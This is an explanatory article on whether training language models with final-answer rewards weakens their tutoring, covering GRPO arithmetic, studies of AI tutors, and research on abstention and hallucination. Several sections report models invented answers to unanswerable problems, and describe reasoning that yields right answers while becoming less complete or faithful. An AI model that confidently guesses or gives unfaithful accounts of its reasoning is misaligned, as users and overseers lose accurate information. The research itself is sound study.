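# Does rewarding only correct final answers make language models worse at coaching students?

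## Rewards for correct answers and the work of a tutor

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it replies. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and coding, and much of the improvement comes from one kind of training. The model attempts many problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes attempts that reach the right answer more likely. The program does not check whether the reply would help someone learn the subject.

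Schools and companies also use language models as tutors, and a tutor who immediately solves every problem is a poor one. This raises the question of whether training a model to produce correct answers makes it worse at helping students find them. The question is hard to settle because language models were giving students full solutions before reasoning models existed, and most findings address only one part of the question.

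### How developers build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. A developer gathers trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, books and code, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but can only continue a text. Nathan Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on training methods with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which developers made by training that base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

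Part of that difference comes from instruction training, in which the model imitates good replies to example requests. Lambert describes this as the stage that teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format, so the tendency to answer appears quite early.

The next stage is preference training, in which people, or these days often other models, compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, so its score for a reply is an estimate of how much a person would have liked it. The developer then uses these scores for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The first model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training shifts the first model towards the kind that scored well.

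Reasoning training uses the same trial-and-error method but replaces the estimate with a check. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where any score depends on a judgement of clarity and completeness. In his other examples, a program can check whether a reply gives the sum of all primes below 20 as 77, or run a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and see whether the tenth is 55. Rewards based on such checks are called "verifiable". *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of models that Lambert helped to build, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLVR as the de facto method wherever a correct answer is available to check against, as in maths and code.

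Verifiable rewards cover slightly more than correct answers. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* were maths problems, and the other half asked for replies that met a stated constraint, which a program can also check. The worry about tutoring concerns a narrower kind, the final-answer reward, which is a training score that depends only on whether the end result is correct, as judged against a known answer or by running tests.

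*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually clear account of such training. The researchers took a base model, skipped the instruction stage, and rewarded it for correct answers in maths, coding and logic, with a further reward for putting its working between the right markers. They did not constrain the reasoning itself. The score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths competition. Its output also grew much longer as it learned to write more private reasoning, the working a model writes for itself before it replies. The fixed text around every training problem described a conversation in which the user asks a question "and the Assistant solves it", with no mention of giving hints.

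Few finished models have such a simple training history. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1, the model it recommended for general use, by adding example conversations, more supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning. It introduced preference rewards in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 training steps. Lambert says the division between preference rewards and verifiable ones is mostly a teaching device, since developers now mix them. So when a finished model tutors badly, it is hard to tell from its behaviour alone which training stage caused the problem.

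### What a tutor does with the same problem

Suppose a student is solving 3(x − 2) = 15. The student writes 3x − 2 = 15 on the next line, gets x = 17/3, and asks for help. Here are three possible replies.

- A full solution: "Multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 6 = 15. Add 6 to both sides, so 3x = 21, and x = 7."
- A hint: "Look at the bracket again. The 3 multiplies everything inside it."
- A question about the attempt: "How did you get from the first line to 3x − 2 = 15?"

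The full solution is correct and complete, but it leaves the student nothing to do except copy. The hint points to the faulty line and leaves the student to repair it and finish the algebra. The question leaves even the search for the mistake to the student, and it also helps the tutor find out what went wrong. A student who replies "oh, I forgot the 2" made a slip and needs no explanation. One who replies "you multiply the x by 3" has a wrong idea about brackets and will make the same error again. A program searching for a 7 would find it in the full solution, but neither the hint nor the question contains the answer.

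*When Help is Unhelpful*, a 2026 working paper on AI tutors by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, defines the main terms education researchers use for these differences. Scaffolding is temporary support that makes a problem manageable, such as splitting it into parts, offering a simpler version, or demonstrating a correct example. Over-scaffolding is support that lowers the demands on the student's thinking more than the situation requires. A push for rigor asks for harder thinking, as when a tutor has the student explain why a correct answer is correct or try a variation alone.

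Which definition applies depends on how far the student has got, so the same hint about the bracket is scaffolding for someone who is stuck and over-scaffolding for someone who was about to spot the error. Handover means giving the student the solution or leaving only trivial work, so a tutor can do it without stating the final number. A tutor who writes "so 3x = 21, what is x?" has done all the work that this student needed to do. A complete worked solution to a different equation, however, can be good scaffolding.

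In 2007, the learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of how a tutoring program should balance giving information against withholding it. They had reviewed experiments with Cognitive Tutors, an older kind of teaching software that responds to a student step by step, and they regarded the problem as open. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, restate it for language models, saying that a student struggles with too little help but learns nothing with too much, because the tutor did the work.

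*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that a tutor who withholds help may turn an impasse into productive struggle, but may also frustrate students until they look for a way round the task. A model that refuses to reveal any answer therefore avoids handover but does not necessarily tutor well. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of treating every explanation as a failure. *TutorMoments* (2026), the research institute Ai2's introduction to the test that Zhang and colleagues built, describes good tutoring as judging what a particular student needs on a particular problem. In its example, a good tutor opens by asking, "What do you know about what the problem is asking?"

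### What happened when students could ask for the answer

The choice between answering and coaching measurably affects learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey, published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The trial consisted of four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on set problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem in concept, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

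The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during the practice period. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with a much longer prompt. For that prompt, teachers at the school supplied the correct solutions, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to those mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the hints itself.

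During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks alone, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so the longer prompt removed the harm but did not improve exam scores. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had.

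The researchers' preferred explanation for the damage GPT Base did is that students used it as a crutch. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and students sent it far fewer messages per problem than they sent to GPT Tutor. GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If its errors had misled students, a logical error on a practice problem should have lowered scores on the matching exam problem, but the researchers found no evidence of that. If students did use GPT Base as a crutch, a more accurate model would not have helped, and might have made copying more attractive.

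The earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both prompts for a problem about the equation of a line. The GPT Base prompt tells GPT-4 to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, which makes the result less surprising. The GPT Tutor prompt requires GPT-4 to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. It also includes the teachers' material, so the trial can't show how much the instructions and the material each contributed.

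The trial supports one part of the argument, that easy access to answers during practice can leave students worse off afterwards. It is not evidence about whether reasoning training makes models give answers away, because the sessions took place in 2023, before the first reasoning models came out. GPT-4 readily gave away solutions without that training.

Later field evidence is mixed. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In one, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, and the assistant lowered students' engagement and grades. In the other, middle-school students who regularly used a maths tutor called Goblins did better on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Liu's data cannot rule out that the regular users did better because they were keener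 on maths.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that final-answer rewards make models worse tutors is really a chain of four claims, and each can be true without the next.

1. The reward favours full solutions. On the equation above, a reply ending in 7 earns the points and a hint earns none. This could hold and still make little difference to behaviour, if the model already solved nearly every such problem outright before reasoning training began. There would be hardly any hints for the training to discourage.

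2. Alternatives to answering fade. The model asks for missing information less often, or abstains less often, meaning that it declines to give an answer when it has no good basis for one. Such a change might stay confined to problems that somebody has posed for solving.

3. The habit spreads to requests that are not "solve this". The student asks for a hint, or for a check of one line, and the model works the whole problem anyway. This is the solving habit in its full form, the tendency to give a complete solution whenever a problem appears, whether or not anyone asked for one. Even then a tutoring prompt might suppress it, much as the longer prompt did for GPT-4 in Turkey, or the model's greater skill at maths might make it better at finding a student's mistake.

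4. Tutoring suffers. Students get more handover and fewer useful questions, and learn less, than they would have with the same model before its reasoning training.

Language models may tutor badly even if final-answer rewards aren't the cause. Macina and colleagues give two reasons why models default to answering, and neither involves those rewards. Pretraining text is full of questions followed immediately by answers. Preference training usually scores one reply at a time, so a question that would help three messages later looks unhelpful to a rater. Both influences come before reasoning training, so a reasoning model that tutors badly is weak evidence that the reward is the cause. Comparing the same model before and after reasoning training, with the same prompt and students, would give far stronger evidence.

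## How a final-answer reward scores a solution, a hint and a question

The first of the four claims is that the reward favours full solutions. For a single training problem, this follows from arithmetic, but so does the fact that in some situations the reward puts no pressure on hints.

### One training step

Reasoning training repeats a short cycle thousands of times. The model writes several complete responses to a problem, called rollouts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program marks each rollout. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make rollouts with good marks more likely and those with bad marks less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 cycles, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem.

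The model sees each problem inside a fixed prompt. DeepSeek's prompt says that "the Assistant solves it", and that the assistant thinks first and "then provides the user with the answer". A template for science problems in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) is just as direct, beginning with an instruction to analyse and solve the problem step by step. A rollout that offers only a hint has therefore not done what the prompt asked, and a low score is fair. A tutor usually works under different instructions, which this kind of training never includes.

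The model has to put its final answer in a box, a piece of typesetting code, so that a program can find it and compare it with a stored answer. DeepSeek's 26,000 maths questions all had numbers, expressions or equations as answers. A match earned 1 and anything else earned 0. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

Some developers check the format first. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral on a reasoning model, describes a rule that gives 0 to any maths response without a boxed answer and marks it no further. A response in the right format gets 0.1 before the program checks the answer. A wrong answer in the right format therefore starts with 0.1, while a good question without a boxed answer gets 0.

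A question to the student contains no boxed answer, so it gets 0. Each rollout is a single response, so nobody replies to the question and it can't earn reward later. Only a reward computed over a whole dialogue could credit the question for what the student did next.

### Eight rollouts of one problem

The usual rule for turning marks into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The group is the set of rollouts for one problem. GRPO gives each rollout a number called its advantage:

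advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the rollout's own reward, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for a problem of moderate difficulty. Five reach the right answer, two reach a wrong one, and the eighth stops after asking, "What have you tried so far?" The rewards are five 1s and three 0s, so the mean μ is 5/8, or 0.625. For rewards of 1 or 0, the standard deviation is the square root of μ(1 − μ), which here is about 0.484. Each correct solution gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77. Each of the other three, including the question, gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29.

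The question gets the same reward as a wrong answer. A rollout that declined to answer would also get that reward, which affects how often the model abstains.

*DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. A tutor's question and a full solution often differ from the first few words, so the opening of the question gets −1.29 and the opening of a correct solution gets +0.77. A hint that goes on to give the correct answer isn't penalized. "The 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket, so 3x − 6 = 15 and x = 7" gets the full reward if the 7 is boxed. The reward penalizes stopping before the answer, which a tutor often has to do.

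How hard the push is depends on the other rollouts in the group.

| Correct solutions out of eight | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each other rollout, including a question |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | no such rollout |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | no such rollout | 0 |

A question does worst when the model would otherwise have solved the problem every time. In a group of seven correct solutions and one question, each solution scores 1 and the rollout that asked a question and stopped scores 0, so the rewards don't distinguish good mathematics from bad.

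Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for marks of 1 and 0, a GRPO update on one problem moves the model towards the average correct rollout and away from the average incorrect one, by an amount equal to σ. The question makes up a third of the incorrect average in the group with five solutions and all of it in the group with seven. After multiplying by σ, the push against the question is about twice as strong in the second group. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by σ, also penalises the question more in the second group, giving it −0.875 compared with −0.625 in the first.

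### Where the reward exerts no pressure

If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick call these silent groups and estimate how common they are from 215,608 maths problems, each with a recorded success rate for Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of groups would be silent. On about 7% of the problems, the model succeeded in all 64 attempts, and more rollouts would never produce a signal from those.

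In a simulated run that started from the same success rates, the share of silent groups rose during training because the simulated model came to solve more of the problems every time. The simulation used one adjustable number per problem in place of a language model, so it checks the formula but doesn't show how a real model would behave. Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard silent groups and sample others, which further concentrates training on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

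The argument is limited for tutoring because current models can easily solve most of what school students ask about. A model that solves 3(x − 2) = 15 every time gets no update from that equation, so further training on it would not strengthen the model's tendency to solve it.

A hint is not penalized in a group where every rollout fails. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) used hints in such groups in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*. When every rollout failed, they added a hint to the problem, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in the style of an expert tutor, and had the model try again. These hints raised the success rate. But the hint was part of the input and the reward went to the solution, so the model got no practice in writing hints.

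A bare hint gets a negative advantage only if it appears in a rollout. Bare hints are probably rare when the prompt says the assistant solves the problem, so direct penalties like the −1.29 above are probably rare too.

Training can still make hints less likely, even if the model never samples one. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so when solutions to a training problem become more likely, the remaining responses together become less likely. A student who pastes in homework and asks for a hint is sending a different prompt, and training can affect the reply only because the same weights produce every response. An update that makes solutions more likely on competition problems may also make them more likely here, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

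GRPO counters this sort of drift with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. In DeepSeek's run the penalty was small (a coefficient of 0.001), and the company replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, such a penalty slows change but doesn't keep the model replying as it did at the start.

### A hint cannot pass a test

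Coding problems follow the same cycle, except that the checker extracts the code from the response and runs it on test cases. The coding template in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* calls for a program that "passes all tests", and the format rule in *Magistral* gives 0 to any coding response without a block of code. A hint such as "Check what your loop does on its last pass" may be just what a student needs, but it contains no code to run.

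DeepSeek's coding set had 17,000 competition questions, with hidden test cases that checked solutions for correctness and speed. It also had 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each included a description of the fault, the faulty program, and unit tests (small automatic checks), at least some of which the program failed. A student who asks a tutor for help with a broken programming assignment brings nearly the same materials.

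The training rewards a repaired program. It doesn't reward pointing to the faulty line and leaving the repair to the student, which is often what a programming tutor should do. If the habit of solving spreads most easily to requests that resemble the training problems, it is likely to appear when a student asks for help with a bug.

### What the mark leaves out

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that an outcome reward (another name for a final-answer reward) does not show which reasoning step caused success or failure. The alternative, a process reward, scores the intermediate steps, so it would detect a bad step in a solution. A question to the student is not a solution, though, and would need some other kind of score.

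The outcome reward also doesn't measure how well a solution suits the student reading it. A clear solution and a garbled one score the same if both end with the right answer, as do a ten-line solution and a ten-page one, whatever the student already knows.

This can lead to a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and whose summaries for the user gave only the final answer. When DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, it had another model rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning as readable solutions to train on. The instructions called for the key steps and a boxed final answer, so the new training data made the replies clearer, but every example was still a full solution.

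When DeepSeek later added preference rewards, a reply that asked a question could score higher than one that answered. Another model judged pairs of replies and was instructed to treat asking for clarification as more helpful than answering on assumptions when a request was ambiguous. But DeepSeek used only non-reasoning questions for these comparisons. Maths and coding problems kept their rule-based rewards, under which asking a question earned nothing.

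In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two qualities of small models' private reasoning that final-answer rewards ignore, before and after training with those rewards. To test whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at successive points and checked whether the model became less likely to give the same answer. To test whether the reasoning was complete enough for someone else to follow, they removed the answer, showed the rest to another model with and without the original question, and checked whether it reached the same answer both times.

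The main experiment used a model with 3 billion weights on 40 puzzle and maths tasks. The first measure fell on 19 of them and the second on 17. On a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved, but the reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices a reader would need. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy went up by more than 50 points.

This evidence applies only indirectly to tutoring, because students don't see private reasoning and the models were small. But it shows that a model can get more answers right without its reasoning becoming easier to follow. It also shows that a model's behavior before training matters, since the tasks where its reasoning was easy to follow at the start tended to be the same ones at the end (a correlation of 0.62).

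Yu and colleagues then picked eight tasks on which both measures had been near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had asked to explain its steps as if teaching a student. With 64 such examples, the second measure reached about 0.65 by the end of training, versus less than 0.1 without them. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, and accuracy stayed about the same. So developers could keep at least these two qualities, which the final-answer reward doesn't score, by training the model on examples first or by adding the qualities to the reward.

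### New ability, or old behaviour more often

Researchers disagree about how final-answer rewards change a model's problem-solving. Some think the training mostly gets a model to produce on its first try solutions it could already produce if given many tries. Others think it also teaches the model solutions it couldn't produce before.

The standard test of whether training adds ability is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is right. If training does add ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the original however large k becomes. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early sign that this lead might not last, since reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts but did not improve pass@k.

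In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared original models with their trained versions on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, the first-attempt score rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts fell. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

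A model with a thousand attempts can reach a short numerical answer through bad reasoning, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model still stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The gain was smaller on two other maths sets and absent on a third, which contained many physics problems unlike those in the training.

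Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The sample is small and the problems came from an easier test than AIME, so both findings could be right.

Coding should be a cleaner test, because a lucky guess will hardly ever pass. But the two teams disagree there too. Wen and colleagues found a trained model clearly ahead on most versions of a coding benchmark, whereas Yue's team, which tested different trained models, saw the base models catch up, as in maths. The details of the training probably matter a good deal.

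Other work suggests that training both adds new abilities and makes existing ones more reliable. Nath and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and counted a gain as new ability only if the untrained model had failed a problem 16 times and the trained model solved it on its first attempt. Every model gained some new ability, but at every size most of the progress came from problems the untrained model could already solve within 16 attempts.

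*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. It attributes these losses to continued training on problems the model already solves fairly often. The most recent study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), concludes that the training changed models' final output in arithmetic but left their internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

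These experiments counted correct answers but not hints or questions, so what they mean for the solving habit has to be inferred. If the training does add ability, the model can give full solutions to problems it used to get wrong. In the Turkish trial, GPT-4 was right only about half the time on the practice problems. A more able model could have given students correct solutions to nearly all of them, even if it were no more inclined to give solutions. Undoing the training would remove the added ability along with these extra solutions, so to keep the ability, the model would have to learn when to withhold a solution.

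If training instead mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, it strengthens a solving habit the model already had. This is probably the better account for school mathematics, since Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model could already solve their easier problem sets, given enough attempts. The trained model could then still give hints and ask questions, only less often, and a prompt that asked for them might be enough to bring them back.

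*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training with a final-answer reward helps when a model's most common answer to a problem is right, and does harm when the right answer is present but less common, because the rarer answer can disappear. A tutor's question is also a rare response to a posed problem. It is arguably more likely to disappear, since a rare correct answer is rewarded whenever the model samples it and a question never is.

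## How reasoning training reduces a model's willingness not to answer

Abstaining on problems that have no solution is the closest behaviour to a tutor holding back an answer that researchers have measured before and after reasoning training. If training makes models abstain less, it probably makes other alternatives to answering less common too, although a tutor holds back for a different reason.

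### Training on problems that always have an answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small models before and after training them on about 40,000 competition maths problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had not. The training used PPO, an older relative of GRPO in which a second network predicts the reward and a rollout's advantage depends on how far its reward exceeds that prediction.

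The researchers added an instruction to every problem, telling the model to put "I don't know." in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. In the standard run every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always scored 0. The run lasted 200 steps of 1,024 rollouts each, or about 200,000 rollouts in total.

The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems so that they had no answer. One example in its instructions starts with a problem in which a runner's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a 5-kilometre race and double the amount for each kilometre after that. The alteration removes the length of the race, so nobody can work out what the parents owe. Other alterations made a quantity vague ("more than 20 white pebbles"), added an impossible condition, asked about a person the problem never mentions, or cut off the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample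 of 300 and judged 87% of the alterations successful. Their agreement with each other was only moderate, since it can take a lot of mathematics to tell whether an olympiad problem still has an answer.

They tested the models on 246 of these altered problems that people had verified, 600 word problems from the UMWP dataset that people had labelled unanswerable, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from the SelfAware dataset, such as where all aliens are located.

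All four models abstained less often on all three sets after training. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 0.30 of the problems before training and 0.08 after it, and the other three models ended at 0.01 or below. Each model was compared with itself before training, so this is good evidence that the training caused the drop. But the models' average abstention rates before training were only between 0 and 0.2, so they were already answering most of the problems that had no answer. The measure was also strict. A reply that pointed out the missing distance but did not put "I don't know" in the box did not count as abstaining.

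### Replacing a tenth of the problems

Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. Only "I don't know" earned the reward of 1 on the unanswerable problems, and only the correct answer earned it on the rest. Each cell below gives the abstention rate after standard training, then the rate after training on the mixture.

| Model | UMWP word problems | SelfAware factual questions | Altered competition problems |
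|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

The smallest model did not abstain reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, and a 1% share had little effect on any model. Adding these problems lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but left it at 0.72 on a harder set. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45.

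The 0.99 on factual questions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well. Every SelfAware question in the test was unanswerable, and all the sets that measured accuracy contained only maths questions.

Even so, the experiment shows that the loss of willingness to abstain depends on the mix of training tasks. The reward was still all or nothing and checkable by a program, and a correct answer to a solvable problem still earned 1. In the standard run, the models learned to answer everything because every problem had an answer. The two instruction-trained models often learned to abstain within 50 steps, compared with 100 to 150 for Qwen2.5-7B, so their earlier training may have helped. Rewards that penalise handing over the answer apply the same idea to tutoring.

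### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong marking gives models a general reason to guess, as it does students sitting an exam that gives nothing for a blank. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better however small p is. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

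They propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a correct answer should earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points by answering and should abstain.

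They mainly discuss the tests that developers use to compare models. A final-answer reward scores answers the same way, and it changes the model's weights directly, whereas a test score only influences what developers decide to do next.

Too large a reward for abstaining can teach a model to abstain from most problems. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on grade-school maths problems, giving it a reward for each correct answer and a smaller, guaranteed reward for "I don't know". The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so their theory predicts that it should keep answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. No run below that threshold ended with the model giving up on answering. When the reward for "I don't know" was too high, the model came to answer at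 most a fifth of the problems. A run just above the threshold can still recover, because practice raises the model's accuracy and so increases the expected reward for answering.

### Whether other models show the same loss

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions and reported that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this average covers only two pairs of models.

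*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, between reasoning models from six families and their instruction-trained counterparts. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if so. The instruction-trained models were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. The researchers attributed this to reasoning training, but the released versions of a model can differ in more than one stage of training. One of the six reasoning models, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitating R1's output, not through reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the reward than Song and colleagues' before-and-after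 test.

The reasoning models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their private reasoning but continued anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on that information. Both findings suggest that these models can often tell when a problem has no answer, and that the failure lies mainly in how they respond.

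The nearest thing to a replication had mixed results. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, also used PPO with rewards only for correct answers, then scored models on problems with a missing premise. An invented answer scored 0, abstaining scored 50 and asking for the missing information scored 100. Qwen3-8B fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B from 29.2 to 5.3, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 3.3 to 6.2. The Llama model rarely abstained or asked to begin with because, unlike the Qwen models, it had not just had supervised training on the team's own data, so it had very little of this behaviour to lose.

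When Tong and colleagues added the "I don't know" instruction to each question, answer-only training no longer reduced Qwen3-8B's abstention. Its abstention score on UMWP was 72.6% before the training and 74.1% after it. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the same instruction did not prevent the decline, perhaps because they had also attached it to every training problem, where answering "I don't know" never earned a reward. A tutoring model that has stopped giving hints by default might still give them when a prompt asks for them.

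### Answering before the question is complete

Students rarely describe a problem in full at first. They usually mention part of it and add the rest when asked. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on this kind of exchange. They split 600 complete instructions for six tasks into pieces and had another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

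In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains a net 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, which can't be answered without the numbers.

The models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction was split across several messages than when they got it in one. They kept about 95% of their original score when all the pieces arrived together as a list, so splitting the instruction had not damaged it. On the maths and coding tasks, the researchers also sorted conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. Conversations with an attempt in the first fifth averaged 30.9 out of 100, and those where the model waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4. Waiting may not account for all of that difference, since models may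 wait more often on problems that are easier for them. On the other four tasks, the models mostly attempted an answer straight away, so the researchers could not make the same comparison.

Reasoning training does not explain these results. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models in the test, kept 64% and 61% of their single-message scores, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, kept 58%. Models without reasoning training also often answered early. But the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as if the user had said them.

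Newer models do better on some multi-turn tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition, but the drops were larger in maths. Even a neutral clarifying exchange, which is common in tutoring and changed nothing about the task, lowered the eight models' accuracy by another 4.4 points on average.

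### Paying a model to ask

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a model's tendency to ask for missing information. Tong and colleagues built a reward for asking. In one of their problems, Olivia attempts all ten questions in a contest and scores 29, and the model must find how many she got right. The original version gives 5 points for a correct answer and takes away 2 for a wrong one, but the altered version leaves out both numbers.

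A model that asks for the missing scoring rule gets the full reward of 1. A formula in terms of the unknown point values gets 0.6. For example, if a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b, Olivia got (29 + 10b)/(a + b) right, which is 7 under the original rule. Abstaining gets 0.3, answering with a stated assumption gets −0.3, and inventing a rule without saying so gets −1. Another language model sorts the replies into these categories because a simple program could not.

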